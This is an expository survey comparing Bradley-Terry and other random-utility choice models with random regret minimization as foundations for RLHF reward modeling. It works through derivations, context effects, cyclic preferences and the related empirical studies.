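# Regret-based and utility-based choice models as foundations for reward modeling

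## How comparisons become a reward, and what "regret" means in each field

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. They collect many such choices, fit the function so that preferred answers tend to get higher numbers, then train the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

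Fitting a reward to comparisons requires an assumption about how people's values produce their choices, because a choice is a yes-or-no fact and a score is a real number. Almost all developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Psychologists and economists have studied such rules since the 1920s, under the heading of discrete choice, and have developed several alternatives. In some of these, people try to avoid regret; in others, they reject any option that fails a test, without weighing its merits. If raters choose in one of these ways, a reward fitted under Bradley-Terry could measure something other than what they value, and the language model would then learn to pursue that instead.

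### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine, and the model writes two answers. Answer A explains in four paragraphs which medicines interact with ibuprofen and why. Answer B says in two lines that a few days' use is usually fine, but omits an important interaction. A rater reads both and picks one. The record of that choice contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not how much better the winner was or what the rater liked about it.

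Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lays out the standard pipeline around such records. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then fit the reward model to comparisons between that model's answers. In the last stage they freeze the reward model and train the language model (the "policy", in reinforcement learning terms) to maximize

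average score − λ × divergence from the starting model

where the divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it has seen, and a policy that wanders far enough will find odd answers that score well and read badly.

This objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales so that the total is one. When λ is 1 and one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. The final policy therefore depends on the size of score gaps as well as their direction, so two choice rules that rank every answer identically can still train different models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the policy directly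 to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry rule, so its results also depend on the choice of rule.

### Where the logistic curve comes from

Say a rater attaches a value r(A) to answer A and r(B) to answer B, and that some noise gets added to each before the rater decides:

U(A) = r(A) + ε(A)  and  U(B) = r(B) + ε(B)

The rater picks the option with the higher total of utility plus noise. Any model of this form is a random utility model, regardless of the number of options or the distribution of the noise. The noise can represent lapses in attention, something the rater didn't know about the options, or differences in taste among raters.

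Write d for r(A) − r(B). The rater picks A whenever ε(B) is less than ε(A) + d, and to turn that into a probability we need a distribution for the noise. The usual pick is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail to the right, for which the chance of falling below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Talebi (2024), in *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation*, gives a short proof of what follows, and with two options it is shorter still. Hold ε(A) fixed at x. The chance that ε(B) falls below x + d is then exp(−e^(−(x+d))). Now average this over all values of x, weighting each by the Gumbel density e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). The exponentials combine, and after substituting t = e^(−x) the average is the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) over t from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). In full:

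P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater picks A over B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time, rising to about 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

*Random Regret-based Discrete Choice Modeling* (Chorus, 2012) recommends the Gumbel distribution as the most convenient choice because it gives a closed-form formula. The distribution has no special psychological justification. Normally distributed noise leads instead to the Thurstone-Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, and the resulting curve is hard to distinguish from the logistic curve in the middle of the range.

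To fit the scores, developers minimize the negative log of the probability that the model gave to what the rater actually did:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

summed over all comparisons. If the current gap is 1 in favor of A and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31. Each training step widens or narrows the gap in proportion to the probability the model had given to the outcome that didn't happen, so a surprising choice pulls about 2.7 times as hard here as an expected one (0.73 against 0.27). Economists would recognize this as a binary logit, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences.

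If 73 of 100 raters choose A from the same pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 1. If all 100 choose A, no finite gap minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the scores move apart. The gap therefore estimates how lopsided the choices are. A typo that everybody notices but nobody cares much about can produce a bigger gap than a serious difference on which raters split. Bradley-Terry assumes that more lopsided choices mean a stronger preference.

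### What the comparisons pin down

Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 4 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 3 on another. Rawat points out that even these differences are known only over the range of answers that the comparisons cover.

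The unit of measurement is also arbitrary. Doubling all the values and the noise doesn't change the choices, so analysts fix the noise at a standard size and read the scores in that unit. This would be harmless if raters were equally noisy about everything. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a noise scale q that varies by prompt. The probability of choosing A over B becomes the logistic function of (r(A) − r(B))/q, and only that ratio can be recovered from binary choices. For example, if raters judge poems much more noisily than arithmetic, a gap of 2 on a poem with q = 2 produces the same 73% probability as a gap of 1 on a sum with q = 1. Since developers normally use one λ for all prompts, the trained policy moves less on the noisy prompts, whether or not people care less about them.

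Bradley-Terry imposes one constraint that comparisons can violate. The odds of A over B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), so for any three answers, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to exactly 1 because the exponents cancel. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A has to beat C 88% of the time.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a small example that breaks the rule. Among three responses, the first beats the second two times in three, the second beats the third two times in three, and the third beats the first two times in three. The odds are 2 in each case, so their product is 8 instead of the 1 that Bradley-Terry requires, and no assignment of scores can fit all three results. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores and predicts a probability of one half for every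 comparison.

Rational raters with consistent preferences can also produce those numbers. Suppose there are three equal groups of raters, and one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority of the pool then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The pool still counts as a random utility model in the broad sense, because a rater drawn at random picks the option he or she values most. The cycle does rule out the narrower Bradley-Terry version, which gives each answer one score and adds independent Gumbel noise.

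### Three or more options

With a longer menu the same derivation gives the multinomial logit:

P(i) = e^(r(i)) / (sum of e^(r(j)) over all options j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. When raters rank several answers, developers can apply the formula to the top choice, then to the best of the remaining answers, and so on. This is the Plackett-Luce model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) present in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* as the natural extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings.

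In the example, the top option is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to be chosen as the next one. Without the third option, the split between them is 73 to 27, which is the same ratio. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it means that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) treat IIA as the property that characterizes the choice model proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. The multinomial logit is the commonly used form of that model.

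Raters could plausibly violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose answers A and B each win half the time, and we add a copy of B with a few words swapped. Under the multinomial logit, each answer now gets a third, so A's share falls from a half to a third. The people who liked B would more plausibly split between its two versions, giving shares of about 50%, 25% and 25%. The ratio of A to B would then change from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. Richer random utility models can handle this. For example, the mixed logit lets tastes vary from person to person, which is enough to break IIA.

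If values and noise don't shift with the menu, a random utility model cannot violate regularity, the property that adding an option never raises another option's choice probability. Any draw of the noise that ranks B first among three options also ranks B first when one of the others is removed, so adding the third option cannot raise B's probability. Feng, Li and Wang (2015) prove a closely related result in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*: in a random utility model, making one option more attractive never raises another's probability. If adding a clearly worse version of B to the menu raises B's share from 50% to 60%, because B now looks good by comparison, no random utility model with fixed values and noise can account for the increase.

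Both the paraphrase and the botched copy produce a context effect, meaning a change in the preference between two options caused by the other options on offer. The paraphrase counts against only the multinomial logit, while the botched copy counts against every random utility model. Chorus's random regret minimization, which scores each option by how far the others outperform it, can produce the botched-copy effect but not the paraphrase effect. Talebi shows from its formula that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends on the menu. Regularity can also fail, because a new option can add a lot of regret to A and almost none to B. With the paraphrase, though, the ratio shifts in the wrong direction. If A and B start out equally likely to be chosen, a near-copy of B adds at least as much regret to A as to B, and A ends up with about a third of the choices or less.

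The literature uses "independence" inconsistently. IIA in the constant-ratio sense implies regularity, because if all the ratios stay fixed and a new option takes some share, the share of every other option must shrink. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, report that neither independence nor regularity implies the other. This doesn't contradict the first result, because their independence condition, from work by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, is weaker and concerns pairs. It requires, roughly, that if A does better than B against one option, A should do at least as well as B against any other.

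### Trading accuracy against brevity

A separate question is how the qualities of an answer combine into a judgment of it. In the ibuprofen example, the long answer A gets 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, and the short answer B gets 6 and 8.

A compensatory rule lets a strength on one attribute make up for a weakness on another. The standard version is a weighted sum of the attributes, and Chorus treats this linear-additive form as the natural counterpart to his own model. If a point of accuracy is worth 1 and a point of brevity is worth 0.5, A totals 10.5 and B totals 10, so the rater picks A about 62% of the time. Cutting B to a single sentence raises its brevity to 10 and puts it half a point ahead. Enough extra brevity can always make up for the missing accuracy, at least if the scale runs far enough.

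Under a non-compensatory rule, shortening an answer can't make up for low accuracy. A rater might reject any medical answer that scores below 7 for accuracy and only then compare the rest on length. That rater would reject answer B at any length because its accuracy score is below 7.

Semi-compensatory rules fall in between. B's brevity makes up for some of its inaccuracy, but once B is already briefer, extra brevity counts for less than the accuracy it lacks. Chorus's model works somewhat like this, because falling behind a rival on an attribute adds regret almost in proportion to the shortfall, while being ahead earns hardly any credit. When there are several options, this favors the ones that do reasonably well on every attribute.

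Bradley-Terry doesn't by itself imply compensatory choice. It describes how scores become choices, but not how a text gets its score. A large neural network could in principle learn a score that falls sharply when an answer contains a dangerous error. The linear sum is an extra assumption that transport economists usually make and reward modelers usually don't.

### The meanings of regret

In online learning, cumulative regret is the total reward an algorithm has lost by not playing the best option from the start. It measures how well an algorithm performs, not how people choose, so it is not the subject here. The other three uses of "regret" all concern human choice.

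The oldest of these meanings comes from economics and requires uncertainty. In 1982 David Bell published *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory. A person picks an action without knowing how the world will turn out, then learns what the other action would have brought. It hurts to learn that the other action would have been better. People foresee this, and Bell proposed that they will give up some money to avoid it. In the simplest form of the theory, an action's value in each possible state of the world is the value of its outcome, plus or minus a term that depends on the difference from the other action's outcome. The action's overall value is the average across states, weighted by their probabilities.

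Regret depends on comparing two gambles' payoffs in each state, so it can produce a preference where expected utility predicts indifference. In an example with three equally likely states, gamble X pays 10, 20 and 30, and gamble Y pays 20, 30 and 10. Both offer the same prizes with the same chances, so an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent. But someone who picks X misses out on 10 in two of the states, while someone who picks Y misses out on 20 in one. If regret grows faster than the amount missed, the single large miss outweighs the two small ones, and the person picks X. If it grows with the square of the amount missed, for example, the total is 400 for Y and 200 for X.

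Caspar Chorus, a transport researcher, applied the idea to choices without uncertainty, where the traveler knows exactly how long each option takes and what it costs. Regret still arises because some rejected option is nearly always better on something. If the train is cheaper but slower than the car, the traveler gives up time by taking the train or money by driving. Attribute-level regret is how far a rejected option beats the chosen one on a single attribute. With three ways to travel and two attributes, each option has four such terms, two for each rival, and the traveler picks the option with the smallest sum. Earlier regret models of this type compared the chosen option only with the best rejected one, but *A new model of Random Regret Minimization* (Chorus, 2010) counts every rejected option that performs well.

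Reinforcement learning researchers use "regret" in yet another sense. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies how people compare two short stretches of behavior, such as clips of a car driving. Most work in the field assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. In the paper's regret preference model, people prefer the clip that departs less from the best action available at each moment, even if neither clip contains that action. This kind of regret is a measure of the behavior in the clip, and nobody has to feel it.

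A lottery ticket shows how the three senses of regret differ. Suppose a ticket costs more than it pays on average. A man declines to buy it, a woman buys it instead, and it wins. In Bell's sense, the man has a great deal to regret. In the sense of Knox and colleagues, he has nothing to regret because declining was the right decision when he made it, while the woman has regret even though she won, because buying was the wrong decision. In Chorus's sense, regret doesn't depend on the draw. Both had regret when they chose, he over the size of the prize he was passing up and she over the price.

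The two kinds of regret also differ mathematically. Chorus's regret depends on which other options are available, so his model violates IIA. For Knox and colleagues, regret depends on the situation and the action taken, so a clip's regret is the same whichever clip it is compared with. They put the negative of that regret into the same logistic formula that Bradley-Terry uses, so their model departs from standard practice only in what the score adds up.

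## The case for random utility and the Bradley-Terry model

Users of the Bradley-Terry model don't have to believe that raters work out a value for each answer, add noise and compare the totals, because a model can predict choices well even if it gets the process wrong. In *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) distinguish between describing how people choose, which nobody can observe, and making predictions about what they choose, which can be checked. They work in transport research, where random utility models have been used for more than 40 years to forecast travel and to estimate what people will pay for a shorter journey. They conclude that such models can closely approximate many, though not all, of the behaviors that critics cite against them.

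The noise term can also be interpreted in more than one way. When the economists Block and Marschak developed random utility in 1960, they used the randomness to represent one person's wavering over repeated choices. Daniel McFadden later interpreted it as variation across a population, and argued that the two interpretations are formally equivalent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) applies the population interpretation to raters. It treats the noise as each rater's personal bias, so a given rater always picks the same answer from a pair.

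### The score can take any shape

Bradley-Terry can closely imitate even the rater who rejects any medical answer below 7 for accuracy, because utility doesn't have to be the weighted sum of attributes that transport economists usually assume. One suitable utility function gives each answer half a point per point of brevity and subtracts 6 if its accuracy is below 7. The long ibuprofen answer (accuracy 9, brevity 3) then scores 1.5 and the short one (accuracy 6, brevity 8) scores −2, so Bradley-Terry predicts that the rater picks the long answer 97% of the time. Brevity can't make up for the penalty, since the short answer would score −1 with a brevity of 10, while an accurate answer with a brevity of 0 scores 0.

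The neural network that learns the score also makes up for a shortage of data. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with public leaderboards for chatbots, where one analysis covered 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. In a reward-modeling dataset, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. The network can still score them because it gives similar texts similar scores.

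Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also assume that the true score varies smoothly with the text's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), and that few comparisons are so lopsided that the result is nearly certain. A sudden drop in the true score at an accuracy of 7 would violate the smoothness assumption, but a steep slope would not.

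A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score that depends only on the prompt and that answer, whatever form the scoring function takes. It therefore can't represent a rater who cares more about brevity when the other answer is long-winded.

### When the right order is enough

Bradley-Terry tries to get the choice probabilities right, and Sun and colleagues argue that this is more than developers need. If the reward model's job is to pick the best of several answers, it only has to rank them correctly. They call a learned score r̂ order-consistent with the true score r if, for any two responses,

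(r̂(1) − r̂(2)) × (r(1) − r(2)) > 0

so that the two scores always agree about which response is better. The learned score can then stretch or squeeze the true one in any way that keeps the order.

Learning the correct order of responses requires much weaker assumptions about raters than Bradley-Terry makes. Each response must have a true score, and a rater's chance of picking the better response must start at one half or above and rise with the difference between the true scores. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller are both special cases. If raters are right more often than wrong on every pair, the rule that agrees with them most often also orders every pair correctly. Any method that maximizes agreement with the raters will therefore learn the correct order, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

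The formal guarantee requires much more than this reasoning suggests. Sun and colleagues show that, for ε below 0.15, the learned order matches the true order on at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs if two conditions hold. The learned order must match the raters' labels with probability at least 1 − δε, and the raters must be right with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε on all but a fraction κ of pairs. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the model has to agree with 99.75% of labels, and raters have to be right about 97% of the time on nearly every pair. Even then, the theorem guarantees a correct order on only 75% of pairs, minus κ. Sun and colleagues regard error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic for human labels, and even at 5% no model could reach the required agreement on fresh comparisons. The case for order consistency therefore depends on the informal argument.

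To test the idea, they trained reward models without the Bradley-Terry formula. They split each comparison into two examples, labeled the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label for one response at a time. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to win against a random opponent, and its log-odds serve as the score. This method works with any standard classifier, including decision trees.

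Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used existing reward models in place of human raters. For each test prompt, the new reward model chose the best of 500 answers, and they measured the improvement with the rater model's score. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and their performance declined less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

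The simulated raters had a single score for each response and made errors at exactly the rate given by the logistic curve. Bradley-Terry was therefore the correct model of the data, but a method that ignored it still tended to do better. This supports the view that the exact probability formula is unnecessary. However, all the choices were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether human choices have an underlying order to recover.

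The same study also compared answers to different prompts, which would help make scores comparable across prompts. These comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the two answers to a given prompt were close in quality. However, a person might struggle to compare a poem with a tax explanation, which a simulated rater can do easily.

Best-of-500 selection depends only on the order of the scores, but under the usual RLHF objective the final policy also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose three answers are equally likely at the start and λ is 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the best answer a final probability of 67%, while scores of 4, 1 and 0, which rank the answers in the same order, give it 94%.

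### Relaxing IIA without giving up utility

In the paraphrase example, the multinomial logit wrongly predicts that adding a reworded copy of B cuts A's share from a half to a third. It does so because it treats the noise in a rater's evaluations of B and the copy as independent, but a rater who underrates B will almost certainly underrate the copy too.

The nested logit, which transport researchers developed in the 1970s, groups similar options into "nests" whose members share some of their noise. With A on its own and B in a nest with its copy, all equally good, A's share is

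P(A) = 1 / (1 + 2^τ)

where τ is 1 if the noise in the nest is independent and approaches 0 as it becomes identical. At τ = 1, each answer gets a third, as in the multinomial logit. At τ = 0.5, A gets 41% and the two versions of B get 29% each. As τ approaches 0, the shares approach the sensible 50%, 25% and 25%. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, derives the same limit for the traditional version of the puzzle, which has a car and two buses that differ only in color. IIA still holds between two options in the same nest. Between options in different nests, as the lecture notes *Generalized Extreme Value Models* explain, the ratio of probabilities depends on everything in both nests but on nothing outside them.

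The analyst has to choose the nests beforehand. The probit model avoids this by drawing all the noise from a joint normal distribution, in which any two options can be correlated to any degree. The model's choice probabilities have no simple formula when there are many options, so analysts usually estimate them by simulation.

The mixed logit instead lets tastes differ. Each person follows a multinomial logit with his or her own weights a, and the overall probability is the average over the population:

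P(i) = ∫ L(i; a) dG(a)

where L is the multinomial logit probability and G is the distribution of weights. Suppose half the raters score A at 4 and both versions of B at 0, while the other half do the reverse. Before the copy appears, A and B split the vote evenly. Afterwards, A gets 96.5% of the first group and 0.9% of the second, or about 49% overall, and each version of B gets about 26%. Every rater obeys IIA, but the pool doesn't. In his textbook, Train adds that the model also allows for correlation between choices over time, which would suit a dataset where the same rater labels hundreds of pairs.

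McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that mixed logit models can approximate practically any random utility model. If the utility function is continuous and bounded, the number of distinct options is limited, and there is no chance of exact ties, then for any tolerance some mixed logit matches all of the model's choice probabilities to within that tolerance. The proof approximates the utility function with polynomials and then adds a little Gumbel noise, which turns each person's choice into a logit.

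The theorem shows that a good approximation exists, but not how to find it. McFadden and Train acknowledge that it gives no guidance on how many terms to include, and that the data may not determine a single answer. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) similarly notes that the result needs a rich class of utilities, such as all high-degree polynomials, and that this flexibility makes the model hard to estimate.

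Simpler random utility models can fall well short of the general class. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) shows exactly when a mixed logit that is linear in the options' characteristics can approximate any random utility model across all the menus drawn from a fixed set. Except in coincidental cases, the number of characteristics must be at least the number of options minus one. In the paper's data on DVD sales, with four products and two characteristics, the model couldn't closely approximate half of the possible preference rankings. This condition would be easier to meet for text, because an embedding may have thousands of coordinates and a rater seldom sees more than a handful of answers. Developers would still have to fit a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and two-way comparisons reveal little about which answers have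 correlated noise.

### What no random utility model can produce

All these models still obey regularity, no matter how the noise is correlated or tastes vary. Hess and colleagues trace this to a basic feature of utility maximization, which is that the utility a person gets from a chosen option doesn't depend on what else was available. The difference in utility between two options therefore can't depend on a third.

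Hess and colleagues allow utility to depend on a reference point set before the choice. A rater is therefore still maximizing utility if they judge every answer against the one a chatbot gave yesterday, but not if their standard shifts with the other answers on the screen.

Some models keep the logit formula but let each option's score depend on the attributes of every option on the menu. McFadden and Train discuss one such model, which economists call "mother logit". It can approximate any choice probabilities that vary continuously with those attributes, including ones that no utility could generate. Hess and colleagues classify most versions of mother logit, along with Chorus's random regret minimization, as outside random utility.

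If τ is −0.5 in the formula above, the nested logit violates regularity, because adding a copy of B raises A's share from 50% to 59%. Batley and Hess (2016), in *Testing for regularity and stochastic transitivity using the structural parameter*, point out that analysts normally force τ to lie between 0 and 1. This constraint can hide a violation in the data, so the nested logit's good track record isn't by itself evidence that people obey regularity.

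Batley and Hess also accept that violations occur, and they describe a reasonable consensus that the effect is prevalent in choice experiments. Joel Huber and colleagues reported it in 1982, using decoys that were similar to one option but clearly worse. Defenders of random utility therefore can't claim that it describes all human choice, and they can claim that reward modeling avoids this problem only if raters don't judge text in the same way.

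### Axioms, abstentions and ties

One can also justify a choice model without assumptions about noise, by deriving it from conditions on choice probabilities. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a generalization of Bradley-Terry that lets raters decline to choose.

The most important condition is monotonicity. If raters pick A over B at least as often as D over E, and B over C at least as often as E over F, they must pick A over C at least as often as D over F. The three-way cycle that Dong and colleagues describe breaks this rule. A beats B and B beats C two times in three, while C beats B and B beats A one time in three, so A should beat C at least as often as C beats A. But A beats C only one time in three.

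Another condition, expandability, applies when raters choose between C and a lottery that gives A or B with equal probability. They must choose the lottery at a rate halfway between their rates for choosing A over C and B over C. Older axioms needed an uncountable set of options, which a set of written answers can't supply, so lotteries provide the missing options.

The remaining conditions govern abstention. Under Bradley-Terry, the probabilities of A over B and B over A add to 1. Here they can add to less, and the remainder is the chance that the rater declines to choose. But if raters can always choose between a zoo and a library, and between a maze and a library, and they prefer both the zoo and the maze to the library, then they must also be able to choose between the zoo and the maze. If nobody ever abstains, the framework reduces to one that Gerard Debreu published in 1958, which includes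 Bradley-Terry as a special case. Debreu's framework allows any increasing curve from score differences to probabilities. To get the logistic curve, the odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A must also multiply to 1 for any three options.

Zhou and colleagues' main result is that developers can combine any training loss in a very broad class with any choice model in the family. This counters the objection that variants of DPO have no basis in choice theory. It also means that the success of a particular loss is not evidence for a particular account of how raters choose.

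Ties are easier to add. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over whole-number ratings, and a response wins when its rating comes out higher. If A is equally likely to get 7 or 8, and B is equally likely to get 6 or 7, A wins 75% of the time and the two tie the other 25%. The distribution can also have two peaks, for an answer that some raters love and others hate. The model is still a random utility model, and its continuous version becomes Bradley-Terry when the ratings follow Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape.

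### Preferences that go in circles

No single score can represent a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no such cycles, some score reproduces every majority preference. They also show that with at least three raters whose rankings are drawn at random from a standard model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

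"At least one" is a weak condition, however. If three raters rank the responses completely at random, the chance that any particular three responses form a cycle is only 1 in 18. But 300 responses can be split into 100 separate trios, and the chance that none of these forms a cycle is about 0.3%. A scalar reward will almost certainly get some comparisons wrong, but it can still get most of the order right, and real raters agree more than random ones do.

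Defenders can also point to Condorcet's paradox, in which the pool has a cycle and none of its members does. The test for random utility with pairs is the triangle condition, which requires that

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

for every three options. Hess and colleagues note that with up to five options, a set of pairwise probabilities fits some random utility model exactly when it passes this test. The cycle with three probabilities of two-thirds adds up to 2, so it just passes. Three probabilities of 75% would fail.

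Raheja and Pochhi say cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, which could happen within one person. But when Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed much of the evidence for intransitive choice in 2011, they found that most individuals did not significantly violate the triangle condition. Batley and Hess report that a later reanalysis largely agreed. Language models acting as judges may be similar. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that their apparent cycles come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, each following Bradley-Terry with some random guessing. On this view, the remedy is to use several scores, each of which can still be a utility.

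Other researchers give up scores as the basis of preference. The general preference model represents each response by a list of numbers v and sets the log-odds of i over j to

v(i)ᵀ W v(j)

where W is a matrix that makes the result change sign when i and j swap places. In two dimensions, responses act like points on a circle, and each one beats those up to half a turn ahead of it. Three points spaced evenly around the circle form a perfect cycle. But their vectors add to zero, so the log-odds of any fourth response against them must also add to zero, and no response can beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dimensions fixes this for some cycles but never for all of them. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry score difference to the cyclic term, so that a clearly better response can win against everything.

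Without a single score to maximize, a policy has to be trained toward a different goal. In Nash learning from human feedback, the goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In a symmetric three-way cycle, that policy gives each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues show that the method produces a policy that always gives the same response only if a majority prefers that response to each alternative.

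The cyclic term has added little to accuracy so far. Huang and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on RewardBench 2, in which reward models pick out good answers from sets of candidates. Bradley-Terry scored 70.10%, the general preference model 70.08% and the hybrid 70.95%. Huang and colleagues stress the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally valid answers, where it scored 74.51% against 73.53% for the other two. All their scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the lead is one item. On a smaller model, Gemma-2B, the hybrid beat Bradley-Terry by 1.7 points overall. However, a benchmark that labels some answers correct and others incorrect can contain few cyclic preferences, so it favors models that assume an order.

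## The case for random regret minimization

A rater who sees several answers side by side may judge each one by what the others do better. Random utility models with fixed values can't represent this. Chorus's 2010 model of random regret minimization is built on comparisons among the options. It has no more parameters than a multinomial logit on weighted attributes, and standard software can estimate it, but it produces context effects that the logit can't. Researchers in transport, marketing and health have compared the two models on dozens of datasets, so there is already much evidence on how it performs.

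### From attributes to a choice

The model applies to options that share a set of attributes, such as the price and duration of a journey. Option i has value x_im on attribute m, and β_m is the weight of that attribute, which the analyst estimates from people's choices. The weight is negative if people want less of the attribute, as with price.

Start with one option i, one rival j and one attribute. If j does better on the attribute, i's regret is the weighted gap between them. If j does worse, i's regret is zero. In symbols, the attribute-level regret is

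max(0, β_m(x_jm − x_im))

A graph of this function has a kink at the point where the two options tie. Chorus smooths it by adding separate Gumbel noise to the zero and to the weighted gap, to represent differences in how people perceive and weigh the attribute, and then averaging over that noise. Apart from a constant, the average is

ln(1 + exp(β_m(x_jm − x_im)))

The next step is to repeat this for every attribute and every rival, and add up the results:

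R_i = Σ_(j≠i) Σ_m ln(1 + exp(β_m(x_jm − x_im)))

With four answers and five attributes, each answer's regret is a sum of 15 such terms. The person then picks the option whose regret is lowest after a further dose of noise. Picking the lowest regret is the same as picking the highest negative regret, so with Gumbel noise the multinomial logit formula applies, with −R_i in place of the utility:

P(i) = e^(−R_i) / (sum of e^(−R_j) over all options j)

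The 2008 version, by Chorus and two colleagues, kept the kinked function and counted only the best rejected option. Because of the kinks, analysts had to write their own estimation code. According to Chorus, that version also fit worse than both the 2010 model and the linear logit in almost every test.

In the 2010 model, two options that tie on an attribute still have a regret of ln 2, or about 0.69. This is harmless because only differences in total regret affect the choice, as Gutiérrez Vargas, Meulders and Vandebroek (2020) point out in *randregret*, a guide to software for these models. The choice does depend on the shape of the curve on either side of a tie. With a weight of 1, falling 2.5 points behind a rival raises regret by 1.89, while moving 2.5 points ahead lowers it by only 0.61.

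The asymmetry grows with the size of the gap. Suppose an answer scores 2.5 points higher than its only rival on brevity and 2.5 points lower on accuracy, and both weights are 1. Gaining another point of brevity would lower its regret by 0.05, while losing another point of accuracy would raise it by 0.95. This makes the model semi-compensatory. Brevity can still make up for poor accuracy, but each extra point offsets little of the regret from a lost point of accuracy, and how much it offsets depends on the rival's scores.

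The formula also shows why the model violates IIA. The ratio of i's probability to j's is e^(R_j − R_i), and both regrets include comparisons with any third option k on the menu.

### A compromise and a decoy

Chorus illustrates the model with two options. Applied to text, his numbers give answer i a score of 1 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, and answer j a score of 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. Both attributes have a weight of 1. When these are the only two answers available, each is chosen half the time. Now suppose there is also an answer k, which scores 1.5 on both attributes.

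Answer i is a point behind j on accuracy and a point ahead on brevity, which gives a regret of 1.627. It is half a point behind k on accuracy and half a point ahead on brevity, which adds 1.448, for a total of 3.075. Answer j has the same total by symmetry. Answer k is half a point behind each of the others on one attribute and half a point ahead on the other, so its total is twice 1.448, or 2.896. The formula gives k about 37% of the choices and i and j about 31% each. A linear logit gives each answer exactly a third, because each answer's two scores add up to 3.

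Marketing researchers call this the compromise effect. People favor an option that is middling on every attribute over options that are strong on one and weak on another. The regret model predicts this because its regret function is curved, so being a full point behind on one attribute adds more regret than being a full point ahead on another removes. The advantage can be larger when the attributes differ in importance. If brevity matters twice as much as accuracy, the regret model's predicted share for k exceeds the logit's by the most, more than 6 percentage points, when k has a brevity of about 1.67 and an accuracy of about 1.33.

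These shares alone don't rule out random utility. If accuracy and brevity had diminishing returns, two scores of 1.5 would be worth more than a 1 and a 2, and an ordinary logit with curved utilities could also predict k's 37% share. But that logit would predict that k beats i when they are the only two answers, whereas the regret model predicts an even split.

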